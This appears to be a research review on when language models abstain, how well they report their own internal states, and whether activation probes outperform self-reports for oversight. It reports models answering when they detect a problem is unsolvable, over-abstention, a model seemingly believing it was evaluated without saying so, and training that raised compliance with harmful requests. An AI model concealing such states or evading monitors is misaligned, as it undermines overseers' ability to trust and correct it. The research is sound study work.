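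Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score each decision against a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and abstaining earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the answer would be right, the expected score for answering is

*p*(1 − τ) − (1 − *p*)τ = *p* − τ

so answering beats abstaining when *p* is greater than τ.

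The average loss from wrongly answering or wrongly abstaining is the distance between *p* and τ. At a threshold of 0.75, answering a question with a 70 per cent chance of success loses 0.05 on average, while answering one with a 5 per cent chance loses 0.70. Close to the threshold, answering and abstaining are worth nearly the same.

In the noisy-threshold model, a decision at distance *d* from the threshold is wrong with probability Φ(−*d*/*σ*), so its average loss is *d*Φ(−*d*/*σ*). This loss is almost zero beside the threshold, even though nearly half of the decisions there are wrong. It peaks at 0.17*σ* when *d* is about 0.75*σ*, then falls. The table compares five ways of deciding at a threshold of 0.75, assuming the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

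| How the model decides | Average loss per question, compared with perfect decisions |
|---|---|
| Reads *p* with noise of *σ* = 0.1, criterion at 0.75 | 0.005 |
| Never answers | 0.03 |
| Reads *p* exactly, but answers whenever it is above 0.3 | 0.10 |
| Answers half of the questions at random | 0.16 |
| Always answers | 0.28 |

Clustered errors therefore do almost no harm here. The displaced boundary in the third row does about twenty times as much harm, and a model with that boundary would do better if it never answered.

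Two other measures describe a model's decisions as a whole. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The average score per question is coverage × (1 − risk − τ), so a model gains from answering only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold τ. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that answers 40 per cent of questions with a risk of 20 per cent averages 0.02 per question. If it answered 80 per cent with a risk of 30 per cent, it would average −0.04.

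### Thresholds that models ignore

A model can estimate *p* well and still abstain badly if it doesn't compare *p* with the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75 per cent, all 12 scored worse than if they had never answered.

The wording of the prompt affected how often the models abstained far more than the threshold did. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

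Moon also told the models the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.04 on a measure where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0. They didn't need any self-knowledge for this task, because the prompt gave them the probability, so closeness to a boundary can't explain these failures.

Larger models respond more to stated thresholds, but not reliably. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. According to Moon, GPT-4o abstained too often, on 47 per cent of questions at a threshold of 10 per cent, even though the best of four options always has at least a 25 per cent chance of being right. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful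 to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for a mistake was far larger than the reward for a right answer.

### Training on the clear cases

Fine-tuning can teach a model to say "I don't know", but the trainer first has to label each question as known or unknown. An and colleagues plotted a model's activations for questions it had answered correctly and incorrectly. The two groups overlapped near a probe's dividing plane and separated further from it. The labels near the plane are noisy, so training on those questions can teach the model contradictory things.

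Their method, GeoDe, leaves those questions out:

1. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions, and the researchers train a probe to predict from its activations which answers are right.
2. They measure how far each remaining training question is from the probe's plane and keep the farthest 25 per cent.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the right answer to questions on the "known" side and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

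An and colleagues compared GeoDe with R-Tuning, an earlier method that labels questions by whether the model answered them correctly and doesn't filter them. The scores below, out of 100, combine how well a model answers questions it originally got right with how well it declines those it originally got wrong. All the training questions came from TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Llama 3 8B, R-Tuning | Llama 3 8B, GeoDe | Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | Qwen3-8B, GeoDe |
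|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 74.4 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 64.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| SciQ | 63.5 | 68.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| SimpleQA | 25.4 | 30.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Distance from the plane seems to matter. Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the farthest quarter of the questions, 74.6 after training on a middle quarter and 73.2 after training on the nearest. But this range is modest, given that the probe could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones for the questions closest to the plane.

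It is less clear that distance is the best filter. In the same test, GeoDe scored 77.6, and a version of it that reads the activations after the answer scored 75.6. The stricter version of R-Tuning, which keeps only questions the model gets right all ten times or wrong all ten times, scored between them at 76.2.

The gains also don't show that the overlap has shrunk. GeoDe removes borderline questions from the training data, but users will still ask them. The scores combine all the test questions, so the improvement could have come entirely from questions far from the plane. To find out, the researchers could fit a new probe to the fine-tuned model and see whether known and unknown questions overlap less. They could also plot how often the fine-tuned model abstains against the original model's success rate on each question, where a steeper curve would indicate a sharper boundary.

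Some of the effect of abstention training is just a change in the model's criterion for answering. When An and colleagues increased the share of "known" questions in a training set of fixed size, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In another test, models received a passage containing the answer. Without abstention training, they answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly and 28.8 per cent incorrectly. With GeoDe, they answered 51.5 per cent correctly and 9.2 per cent incorrectly, losing almost exactly one right answer for each mistake avoided. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake matters more than giving a right answer.

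### Better answers or better choices?

Reinforcement learning can train abstention without labelling questions in advance. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model maximises its expected reward by answering only when it has more than a 50 per cent chance of being right. When abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, training quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing.

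Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, asked whether such training improves a model's choice of when to answer. They compared methods at equal coverage (the share of questions answered), because a model can lower its error rate just by answering less. For example, a model that answers 5 per cent of questions and gets 99 per cent of them right may be no better at choosing than one that answers 80 per cent and gets 90 per cent right, since the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5 per cent of questions it was most confident about.

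At coverage *c*, the risk is

*r* = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *r*₀ is the model's error rate before any training or abstention. *A* measures how much the model's answers improved. It is the number of wrong answers that became right minus the number of right answers that became wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. *D* measures how well the model chose which questions to withhold. It is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

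Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, a risk of 23 per cent. If training also corrects seven of those 16 errors, the risk falls to 13 per cent, although the model is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

Zhang and colleagues measured *A* and *D* for three models on three sets of factual questions. They compared TruthRL with simpler methods that leave the original model unchanged and withhold its least confident answers. One of these methods samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy.

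| How the withheld questions were chosen | Share the original model got wrong (*D*) |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 59.5% |
| P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer | 74.8% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |

Based on the models' original error rates, withholding questions at random would have given about 55 per cent, so log-probability was hardly better than chance. TruthRL and semantic entropy were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all nine combinations of model and question set. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from *A*, which averaged 5.1 per cent. TruthRL had lower risk because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was better at selecting which questions to abstain from.

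The two methods can have equal averages and still withhold answers to different questions. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, and *D* doesn't show whether TruthRL catches more of those errors. These consistent errors do the most harm because the answer's chance of being right is far below the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and used a separate confidence measure to decide which answers to withhold, an approach they call TAPS. With a probe as the confidence measure, TAPS had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at equal coverage and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so its advantage over TruthRL is small.

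Terven and colleagues also had more success with a separate selector, trained to judge Qwen3-14B's answers, than with changes to reinforcement learning. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent and lowered risk from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent, compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence. The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gains, though each run used only 504 questions. On another set of questions, even the selector scored worse than never answering.

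The threshold is also easier to move when the decision to abstain is made outside the model. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should put the threshold at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. This could happen if few questions had success rates between 25 and 75 per cent. But for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions, coverage fell from 45.5 to 38.2 per cent as the reward for abstaining decreased, when it should have risen.

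### Questions that have no answer

The methods above were tested mainly on questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some had false premises or no known answer, while others left out necessary information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

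Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics, which that training covered. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

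Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found more evidence that models can detect that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it. They tested five reasoning models on an existing set of unsolvable mathematics problems, some of which lacked a key fact. The models abstained on between 17 and 54 per cent of them. Yet for most of the models, probes on their activations at the end of the reasoning could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When the researchers monitored the reasoning and prompted the models to abstain, the abstention rate of the model that had abstained least rose from 17 to 61 per cent, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point. Most of that model's failures to abstain therefore seem to come from a bias towards answering rather than from weak internal evidence that the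 problem is unsolvable.

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about 62,411 things that do not exist. They made up names by recombining parts of real ones, as in "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of text with more than two trillion tokens. Six models wrongly accepted that the thing existed 16 per cent of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning 33 per cent of the time when asked what the name meant.

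The contrast was larger for GPT-OSS-20B on its lowest reasoning setting. It accepted invented terms as real only 4 per cent of the time, but when asked where they came from, it gave an answer 73 per cent of the time. The terms were equally unfamiliar, so wording the question as if the term existed seems to have changed the model's criterion for answering.

Some of these answers may be more reasonable than the benchmark allows. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model could work out what the phrase would mean without making up any facts.

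Whether unanswerable questions are near a boundary depends on what we measure. Suppose a question asks what dose of a drug to give a dog but leaves out the dog's weight. A model could give the right dose only by luck, so if we measure the chance of a right answer, the question is as far below the abstention threshold as a question can be. But adding the weight would make it answerable, so its wording is very close to that of an answerable question.

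Invented names are also close to real ones in familiarity. Jung and Gonen found that, across models and prompts, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare names, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection. The correlation with common names was only 0.322. If models judge whether they can answer by how familiar a name seems, invented names are borderline cases.

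A model's errors could cluster near the boundary on the scale it uses, familiarity, and still be far from the threshold on the scale that determines how much harm they do. The margin-for-error principle could then be true of the model's judgements about familiarity, but its decisions about whether to answer would be no safer.

Abstention training on ordinary trivia seems to carry over to some of these cases. After R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B declined more than 90 per cent of the questions in each of three sets of unanswerable questions that An and colleagues used. Qwen3-8B declined 78 per cent of questions about artificial entities after R-Tuning and 94.5 per cent after GeoDe, but it declined about 68 per cent of questions with false premises after either method. However, a model that declined everything would score 100 per cent on these tests. Jung and Gonen found that the models that most often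 declined questions about invented names also tended to decline more questions about common ones.

### Handing the question to a teammate

A model can also show its confidence by choosing whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) introduces the Delegate Game, in which a model makes this choice and tries to maximise the team's number of right answers. The model first sees how the teammate did on other questions. If the teammate is right with probability *q*, the model should answer when its own probability *p* of being right is greater than *q*. A wrong choice lowers the team's expected number of right answers by |*p* − *q*|.

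Almost all of Ackerman's models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they adjusted their threshold. This differs from Moon's result, though Ackerman's models were mostly much larger than Moon's and learned the threshold from examples rather than from a stated rule.

They were worse at choosing which questions to delegate. Ackerman correlated these choices with whether the model had earlier answered each question correctly, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as question length. The correlation was never above 0.3. An interim report on the same game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, gives a maximum of 0.32 without that control. If a model got half of the questions right and answered half of them in the game, a correlation of 0.32 would mean that it answered 66 per cent of those it could get right and 34 per cent of those it couldn't, which is a d′ of about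 0.8.

Part of the problem is that the models had little information about whether their answers were right. Where Ackerman could see the models' answer probabilities, those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, and even 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.95. The models also didn't fully use this information, since the correlation between their choices and the uncertainty in those probabilities stayed below 0.5.

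Many models also had a misplaced criterion for delegating. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, while GPT-4.1 delegated too little. Some models delegated too little even when their teammate had answered every question correctly. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

The models often relied on the type of question instead, sometimes in the wrong direction. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Nearly 30 per cent of the question features that reliably predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. These errors have no particular connection to the threshold, because a model that delegates every numerical question will also delegate those it is almost certain to get right.

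## Whether reading activations gives a smaller margin than asking

Models often carry information about their own states that doesn't appear in their answers. For example, signs of an injection can fade in a model's last layers. An overseer with access to the activations could therefore read the state with a probe instead of asking the model.

In the noisy-threshold model, keeping errors below 5 per cent requires a state to be about 1.6*σ* from the boundary, where *σ* is the noise in the reading. Suppose a researcher changes the state by an amount Δ and measures how well an instrument separates changed states from unchanged ones. Its d′ is Δ/*σ*, so its margin is

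*m* = 1.6*σ* = 1.6Δ/d′

If a probe has twice the d′ of verbal reports about the same change, its margin is half as wide. If a method's d′ is zero, it lacks access to the state, and no distance is enough for it to detect a change reliably.

### Asking models whether something changed

The most direct comparison comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara ran questions from 12 standard benchmarks through eight open models, then ran them again while altering the activations, for example by setting them to zero, rescaling them or adding noise. In the main tests, before answering the benchmark question, the model had to say whether its computation had changed, so it could not infer the change from its own output.

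Ferrara compared these reports with answers from sham runs, in which the model got the same questions but nothing was altered, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit. Another control applied a random perturbation at the same place, to test whether a model was detecting the particular alteration or just a general disturbance. This test requires the random perturbation to disturb the model's next-token predictions as much as the real alteration does. Ferrara achieved this only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random perturbation was about 40 per cent more disruptive, and for the other six models Ferrara did not match the disruption at all.

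The largest test used 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from Qwen and Mistral. The two models claimed a change only 0.14 percentage points more often in altered runs than in sham runs, which gives the pooled AUROC of 0.5007. A statistical test put the true advantage over guessing below 0.0015. The direction of the difference depended on the scoring. Ferrara excluded answers that the software could not read, and counting them as not claiming a change moved d′ from 0.004 to −0.12.

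Ferrara also trained a probe for each of these two models on 144 activation vectors from altered and sham runs and tested it on 48 others. The probes' d′ values below assume that the probes were unbiased.

| Model | AUROC of yes-or-no reports | Probe accuracy | Probe d′ | Probe margin, relative to the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5005 | 95.8% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5011 | 75.0% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

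With only 48 test vectors, Mistral's true probe accuracy could be between about 61 and 85 per cent. But when Ferrara retrained the probes on 200 sets of shuffled labels, none did as well as those trained on the real labels. The signal was clearer in later layers, where probes at layers 20 and 24 made no mistakes in either model. A probe at layer 31 of Mistral, just before its output, also made none.

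### Why this is not just a wide margin

If the reports had a very wide margin, stronger alterations would eventually make them reliable. Taken literally, a d′ of 0.004 implies a margin about 400 times the size of the alteration, but the sign of that estimate depends on the scoring, so it can't support the extrapolation.

Ferrara varied the strength of the alterations but declined to report a dose-response estimate, partly because the overall effect was too close to zero. The pooled result still limits how much the reports could have improved with strength. For yes-or-no reports, the pooled advantage over guessing is the average of the advantages at each strength. Even if the strongest tenth of the alterations produced the whole effect and the other reports were at chance, the AUROC for that tenth would be below 0.515.

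Simple probes could detect the alterations, so they were not too faint. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen also learned to report similar changes, so the network can pass such information to its answers. A second set of tests on three models covered other components and layers from 8 to 31, and the models' reports were again no better than guessing.

Some of the probes' advantage comes from their training rather than from reading activations. They were trained on labelled examples to recognise altered activations, while the models had no examples and could not compare the altered run with a normal one.

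The models' reports did respond to some disturbances. Phi-4 claimed a change in 58 per cent of runs with a random perturbation, compared with 30 per cent of runs with the real alteration. For GLM-4-9B, the figures were 38 and 7 per cent. Ferrara had not matched the random perturbations to the real alterations for these models, so the random ones may have been more disruptive or may have pushed the answers towards yes. The evidence for missing access therefore applies only to the kinds of alteration that Ferrara tested.

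In a smaller test, Qwen's stated confidence differed between altered and sham runs, but its yes-or-no answers did not. It said that nothing had changed on all 94 altered runs and all 96 sham runs with readable answers. Its average confidence in that answer was 62 per cent on the altered runs and 86 per cent on the sham runs. The AUROC of 0.647 for confidence corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, or a wide margin of about three times the size of the alteration. Ferrara could not detect any margin for the yes-or-no answers.

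This is weaker evidence than the main result. Qwen had the highest score of the eight models, and only one other model's confidence predicted better than chance whether its report was right. The alteration might also have lowered Qwen's confidence in any answer it gave. Asking for its confidence in an unrelated fact during the same runs would test this.

### Ratings that follow a state the question has changed

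Asking can also change the state that the overseer wants to know about, as Martorell and Bianchi found with ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. The ratings did respond when the researchers added a probe's direction to the models' activations or subtracted it, moving the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between adding and subtracting was 0.9 to 2.1 points on the scale from 0 to 9. In the two smallest Llama models, the probe's direction had a larger effect than all 20 random directions of the same length in four of eight cases.

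However, the state that influences the rating is mostly the state after the question. The question changes the rank order of the probe readings, so an overseer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation was only 0.12 between a reading at the start of the answer to the rating question and one at the start of the reply the model gave when the conversation continued without that question. The model could still look back at its earlier text, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did.

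The resulting margin is too wide to be useful. Even where ratings were reliably related to earlier readings, the relationship explained only 2 per cent of the variation, a correlation of about 0.14. If ratings and readings are both normally distributed, a state two standard deviations below average would produce a below-average rating only 61 per cent of the time. For that to happen 95 per cent of the time, the state would have to be more than 11 standard deviations below average, which practically never occurs.

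Over ten turns of conversation, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe readings fell. The ratings also often seemed to reflect the wrong state. Even after the question, a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, were no better in this respect.

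### Which errors a model can correct

Probes may also reveal things that the model's ordinary answers don't. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct and let the model try again. This raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent.

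When checking its own answers, Gemma accepted 98 per cent of the right ones and 68 per cent of the wrong ones. Its d′ was 1.67, and an unbiased reporter with the same sensitivity would have accepted only about 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Most of the errors it accepted therefore came from a criterion biased toward acceptance.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at the line break just after each answer, before the request to check it. Among wrong answers, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 which ones Gemma would later reject. The best combination of ordinary signals, such as stated confidence and answer probability, reached 0.715. So Gemma's verdict was largely determined before the request to check the answer.

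Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. A separate probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence (0.524) and the strength of Gemma's verdict (0.531) were little better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.614 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.4, so the probe's own margin is wide. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, reaching 0.774 compared with 0.568 for the ordinary signals.

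These results show that the activations contain information about which errors the model can fix. They don't show that the model would fail to report this information, because Kumaran and colleagues had only its stated confidence in its first answer and never asked it to predict whether its correction would succeed.

### Probes have margins too

Like any noisy instrument, a probe should make most of its errors near its threshold. For example, a probe that separates questions a model can answer from those it can't should err most where the two groups overlap. If sensitivity is proportional to the size of Ferrara's alterations, halving them would lower the layer-16 probe's accuracy from 96 to about 81 per cent for Qwen and from 75 to 63 per cent for Mistral.

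Rare states are hard to detect reliably even with a good probe. Suppose an overseer sets the threshold of Ferrara's layer-16 probe for Qwen so that it raises a false alarm on one normal run in a thousand. It would catch about 64 per cent of the altered runs. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe for Mistral would catch about 4 per cent. If only one run in a thousand is altered, false alarms would outnumber real detections with either probe.

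What a probe measures also depends on its labels. The probe that predicted Gemma's verdicts was trained on those verdicts, so an overseer who used it to find errors would miss most of the wrong answers that Gemma accepts. Martorell and Bianchi trained their probes on replies from a model they had told to act happy or sad, bored or interested. They acknowledge that such probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state. They reply that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't even follow the emotion in the model's previous message.

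A probe that works on one kind of input may not work on another. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their tests on a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The signal for detecting errors carried over between tasks, but the directions that predicted successful corrections in the two tasks were almost unrelated. A probe trained to find correctable mistakes in trivia would probably need new labels to find them elsewhere. An overseer looking for a kind of misbehaviour that has never occurred may have no real examples to train a probe on.

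A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use, so finding a signal with a probe isn't enough to show that the signal influences what the model does. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues removed information about the answer from the prompt, which cut Gemma's d′ for detecting its errors from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer brought d′ back to 0.89. Restoring them at two later positions had no effect, even though probes could predict the verdict there too.

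### What a self-report has to beat

There is little reason to ask the model if an outsider can learn the same thing just as reliably with no more effort. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* therefore defines a process as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

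Song and colleagues proposed this in response to Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, who count an accurate self-description as introspection if the state it describes helped to cause it. Song and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on them while they slept, and correctly says they have a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

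Their experiments on sampling temperature showed the same problem in language models. Models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They also estimated their own temperature no more accurately than they estimated another model's from its text.

Probes make this standard harder to meet. A trained linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B needs 3,584 multiplications to read one activation vector, while the model needs billions to produce a single token. Where a good probe exists, asking has to be more reliable than the probe to justify the extra computation, and in Ferrara's tests it was far less reliable. However, a probe's labelled examples may count as "special knowledge of the situation". If so, a report could meet the standard for states that nobody has labelled, even if a trained probe would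 do better.

The comparison also depends on access to the model. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the question as whether a report depends on "internal states that are inaccessible to outside observers" or on inference from public evidence. Fewer states are inaccessible to a developer who can read the activations. Outsiders usually can't see a commercial model's activations, so a self-report may be the only evidence they have.

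### Translating activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in words and don't need labelled examples of each state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

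The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with other methods. But a weak state changes an activation only slightly, so leaving it out of the description should barely worsen the reconstruction. These tools may therefore have their own margin, within which they miss weak states.

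Anthropic has made monitoring activations a higher priority, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

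## What training for accurate self-reports changes

Training can make self-reports more accurate by narrowing the margin around a boundary or by moving the reported boundary closer to the true one. Moving the boundary reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while narrowing the margin can reduce both. A rise in accuracy doesn't show which has happened.

### Telling a narrower margin from a moved boundary

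Suppose a detector reports half of the injections at a certain strength and gives a false positive on 0.1 per cent of control trials. Its sensitivity, d′, is 3.1. Lowering its criterion by 1.1*σ* raises the hit rate to 86 per cent, but also raises the false positive rate to 2.3 per cent. Doubling its sensitivity while keeping the criterion fixed raises the hit rate to 99.9 per cent with no extra false positives.

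The two changes also differ in their effects on weaker and stronger injections. The table assumes that the reading grows in proportion to strength, and sets the original test strength at 1.

| Detector | False positives | Hits at strength 1 | Strength for 5% hits | Strength for 50% hits | Strength for 95% hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 50% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| Lower criterion | 2.3% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.65 | 1.18 |
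| Doubled sensitivity | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Before training, the hit rate climbs from 5 to 95 per cent as strength increases by 1.06. Lowering the criterion moves this range towards zero without narrowing it, while doubling the sensitivity halves its width. An experimenter can therefore plot reports against strength before and after training to check whether the curve has shifted or become steeper. Control trials also help, if there are enough to measure a low false positive rate.

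### Models trained to detect injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report injected concepts. In half of the detection examples, they injected a concept and the model had to name it. In another quarter, they did the same, but the prompt suggested the wrong concept. The rest contained either a random vector of the same length or no injection, and the right answer was no.

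They then tested the models on 121 new concepts at strengths from 1 to 8. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of the injections, up from 7.9 per cent before training, and named the right concept 71.2 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B did worst, detecting 43.3 per cent. No model gave a false positive on 125 clean prompts, which suggests a true rate below about 2.4 per cent. But Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4 to 6 per cent in a separate test of different injection positions.

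Qwen's answers almost certainly became more sensitive to injections, because a lower criterion can't plausibly explain the improvement. Assuming normally distributed noise, the criterion would have had to fall by 3.1*σ* to raise the hit rate from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent. If the false positive rate was still below 2.4 per cent after that shift, it must have been below one in five million before it.

The information may have been in the model before training. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that a simple linear map could predict how untrained Gemma carried injected vectors through its later layers almost as well as it could for the trained model. But in the untrained model, the resulting vector pointed in a direction that did not trigger a report. Training seems to have connected the existing information to the answer.

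Gemma reported no injections before training, so there is no earlier curve to compare with the trained one. After training, it detected none at strength 0.5, 56 per cent at strength 1 and 94 per cent at strength 2. If the reading grew in proportion to strength, a noisy-threshold model fitted to the last two figures would predict 29 per cent detection at strength 0.5 and false positives on about a tenth of clean prompts. Gemma showed neither, so its curve is steeper near the boundary than the noisy-threshold model predicts.

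The mix of training examples may explain why. Plain injections at strength 0.5 made up about a twelfth of the detection examples, while examples with random noise or no injection made up a quarter. A model that could not tell these cases apart would be right more often by answering no to all of them.

### A boundary around familiar injections

Detection also depended on how closely a vector's direction matched that of the training vectors. Fonseca Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors by several methods and rescaled them all to the same length. When a method's vectors had a cosine of about 0.8 or more with the training vectors, Gemma detected at least 89 per cent of them. It detected 64 per cent when the cosine was 0.7, at most 9 per cent when the cosine was below 0.3, and no random vectors.

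The random vectors are a special case, because training had taught Gemma to answer no to them. Zou and colleagues found that untrained models rarely locate random vectors either. But the other unfamiliar vectors did represent concepts, and Gemma missed nearly all of those too.

Training therefore seems to have sharpened the boundary for familiar injections but left unfamiliar ones outside it. When the trained Gemma answers no, an overseer can conclude at most that nobody has altered its activations in a familiar way. Stronger injections would help show whether Gemma misses the unfamiliar vectors only because they are close to the boundary. A vector with a cosine of 0.29 has 29 per cent of its length along the familiar direction, so making it 3.5 times as long would bring its component in that direction up to full strength. If Gemma still didn't report it, closeness to the boundary would not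 explain the miss.

Ferrara reproduced the training in Qwen2.5-7B with 400 directions and tested the trained model on 100 others. The test shows that the model has not just memorised its examples, but it can't show where the detector stops working, because the new directions come from the same source.

The training also damaged the models' general abilities, and Gemma's most severely. The researchers had trained an adapter, whose effect they could scale down:

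| Share of the adapter applied to Gemma | Detection | General knowledge test | School mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| All | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

The training also weakened refusals. With no injection, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after the training, up from 1 per cent. In all five models tested, injected vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer succeeded more often after training, so detecting injections did not help the models resist them. An overseer who trains a model this way may get accurate reports, but they will describe a model that is noticeably different from the original.

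### Training on a forced choice

Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection, then averaged the results over many layers and strengths. Llama 1B's accuracy rose from 9.6 per cent, about chance, to 60.6 per cent. The larger models improved less, from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent for Llama 3B and from 16.8 to 28.3 per cent for Llama 8B.

Here too, the gains depended on the training examples. Llama 1B reached only 28.2 per cent when all the training injections were at one layer, and 14.9 per cent when the injections were random vectors instead of concepts.

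Hahami and colleagues also tested the models on a task they had not been trained on, judging which of two injections was stronger. One version of Llama 1B improved from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that the training taught a general way of reading injections. But guessing gives 50 per cent, so on average the model went from systematically wrong to about chance, though it got every comparison right at its best layer and strengths.

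Singh and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity for introspection. Consistent with this, transfer was weak on average, and a trained bias vector made Gemma better at detecting injections but worse at recognising inserted replies.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so guessing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

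*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

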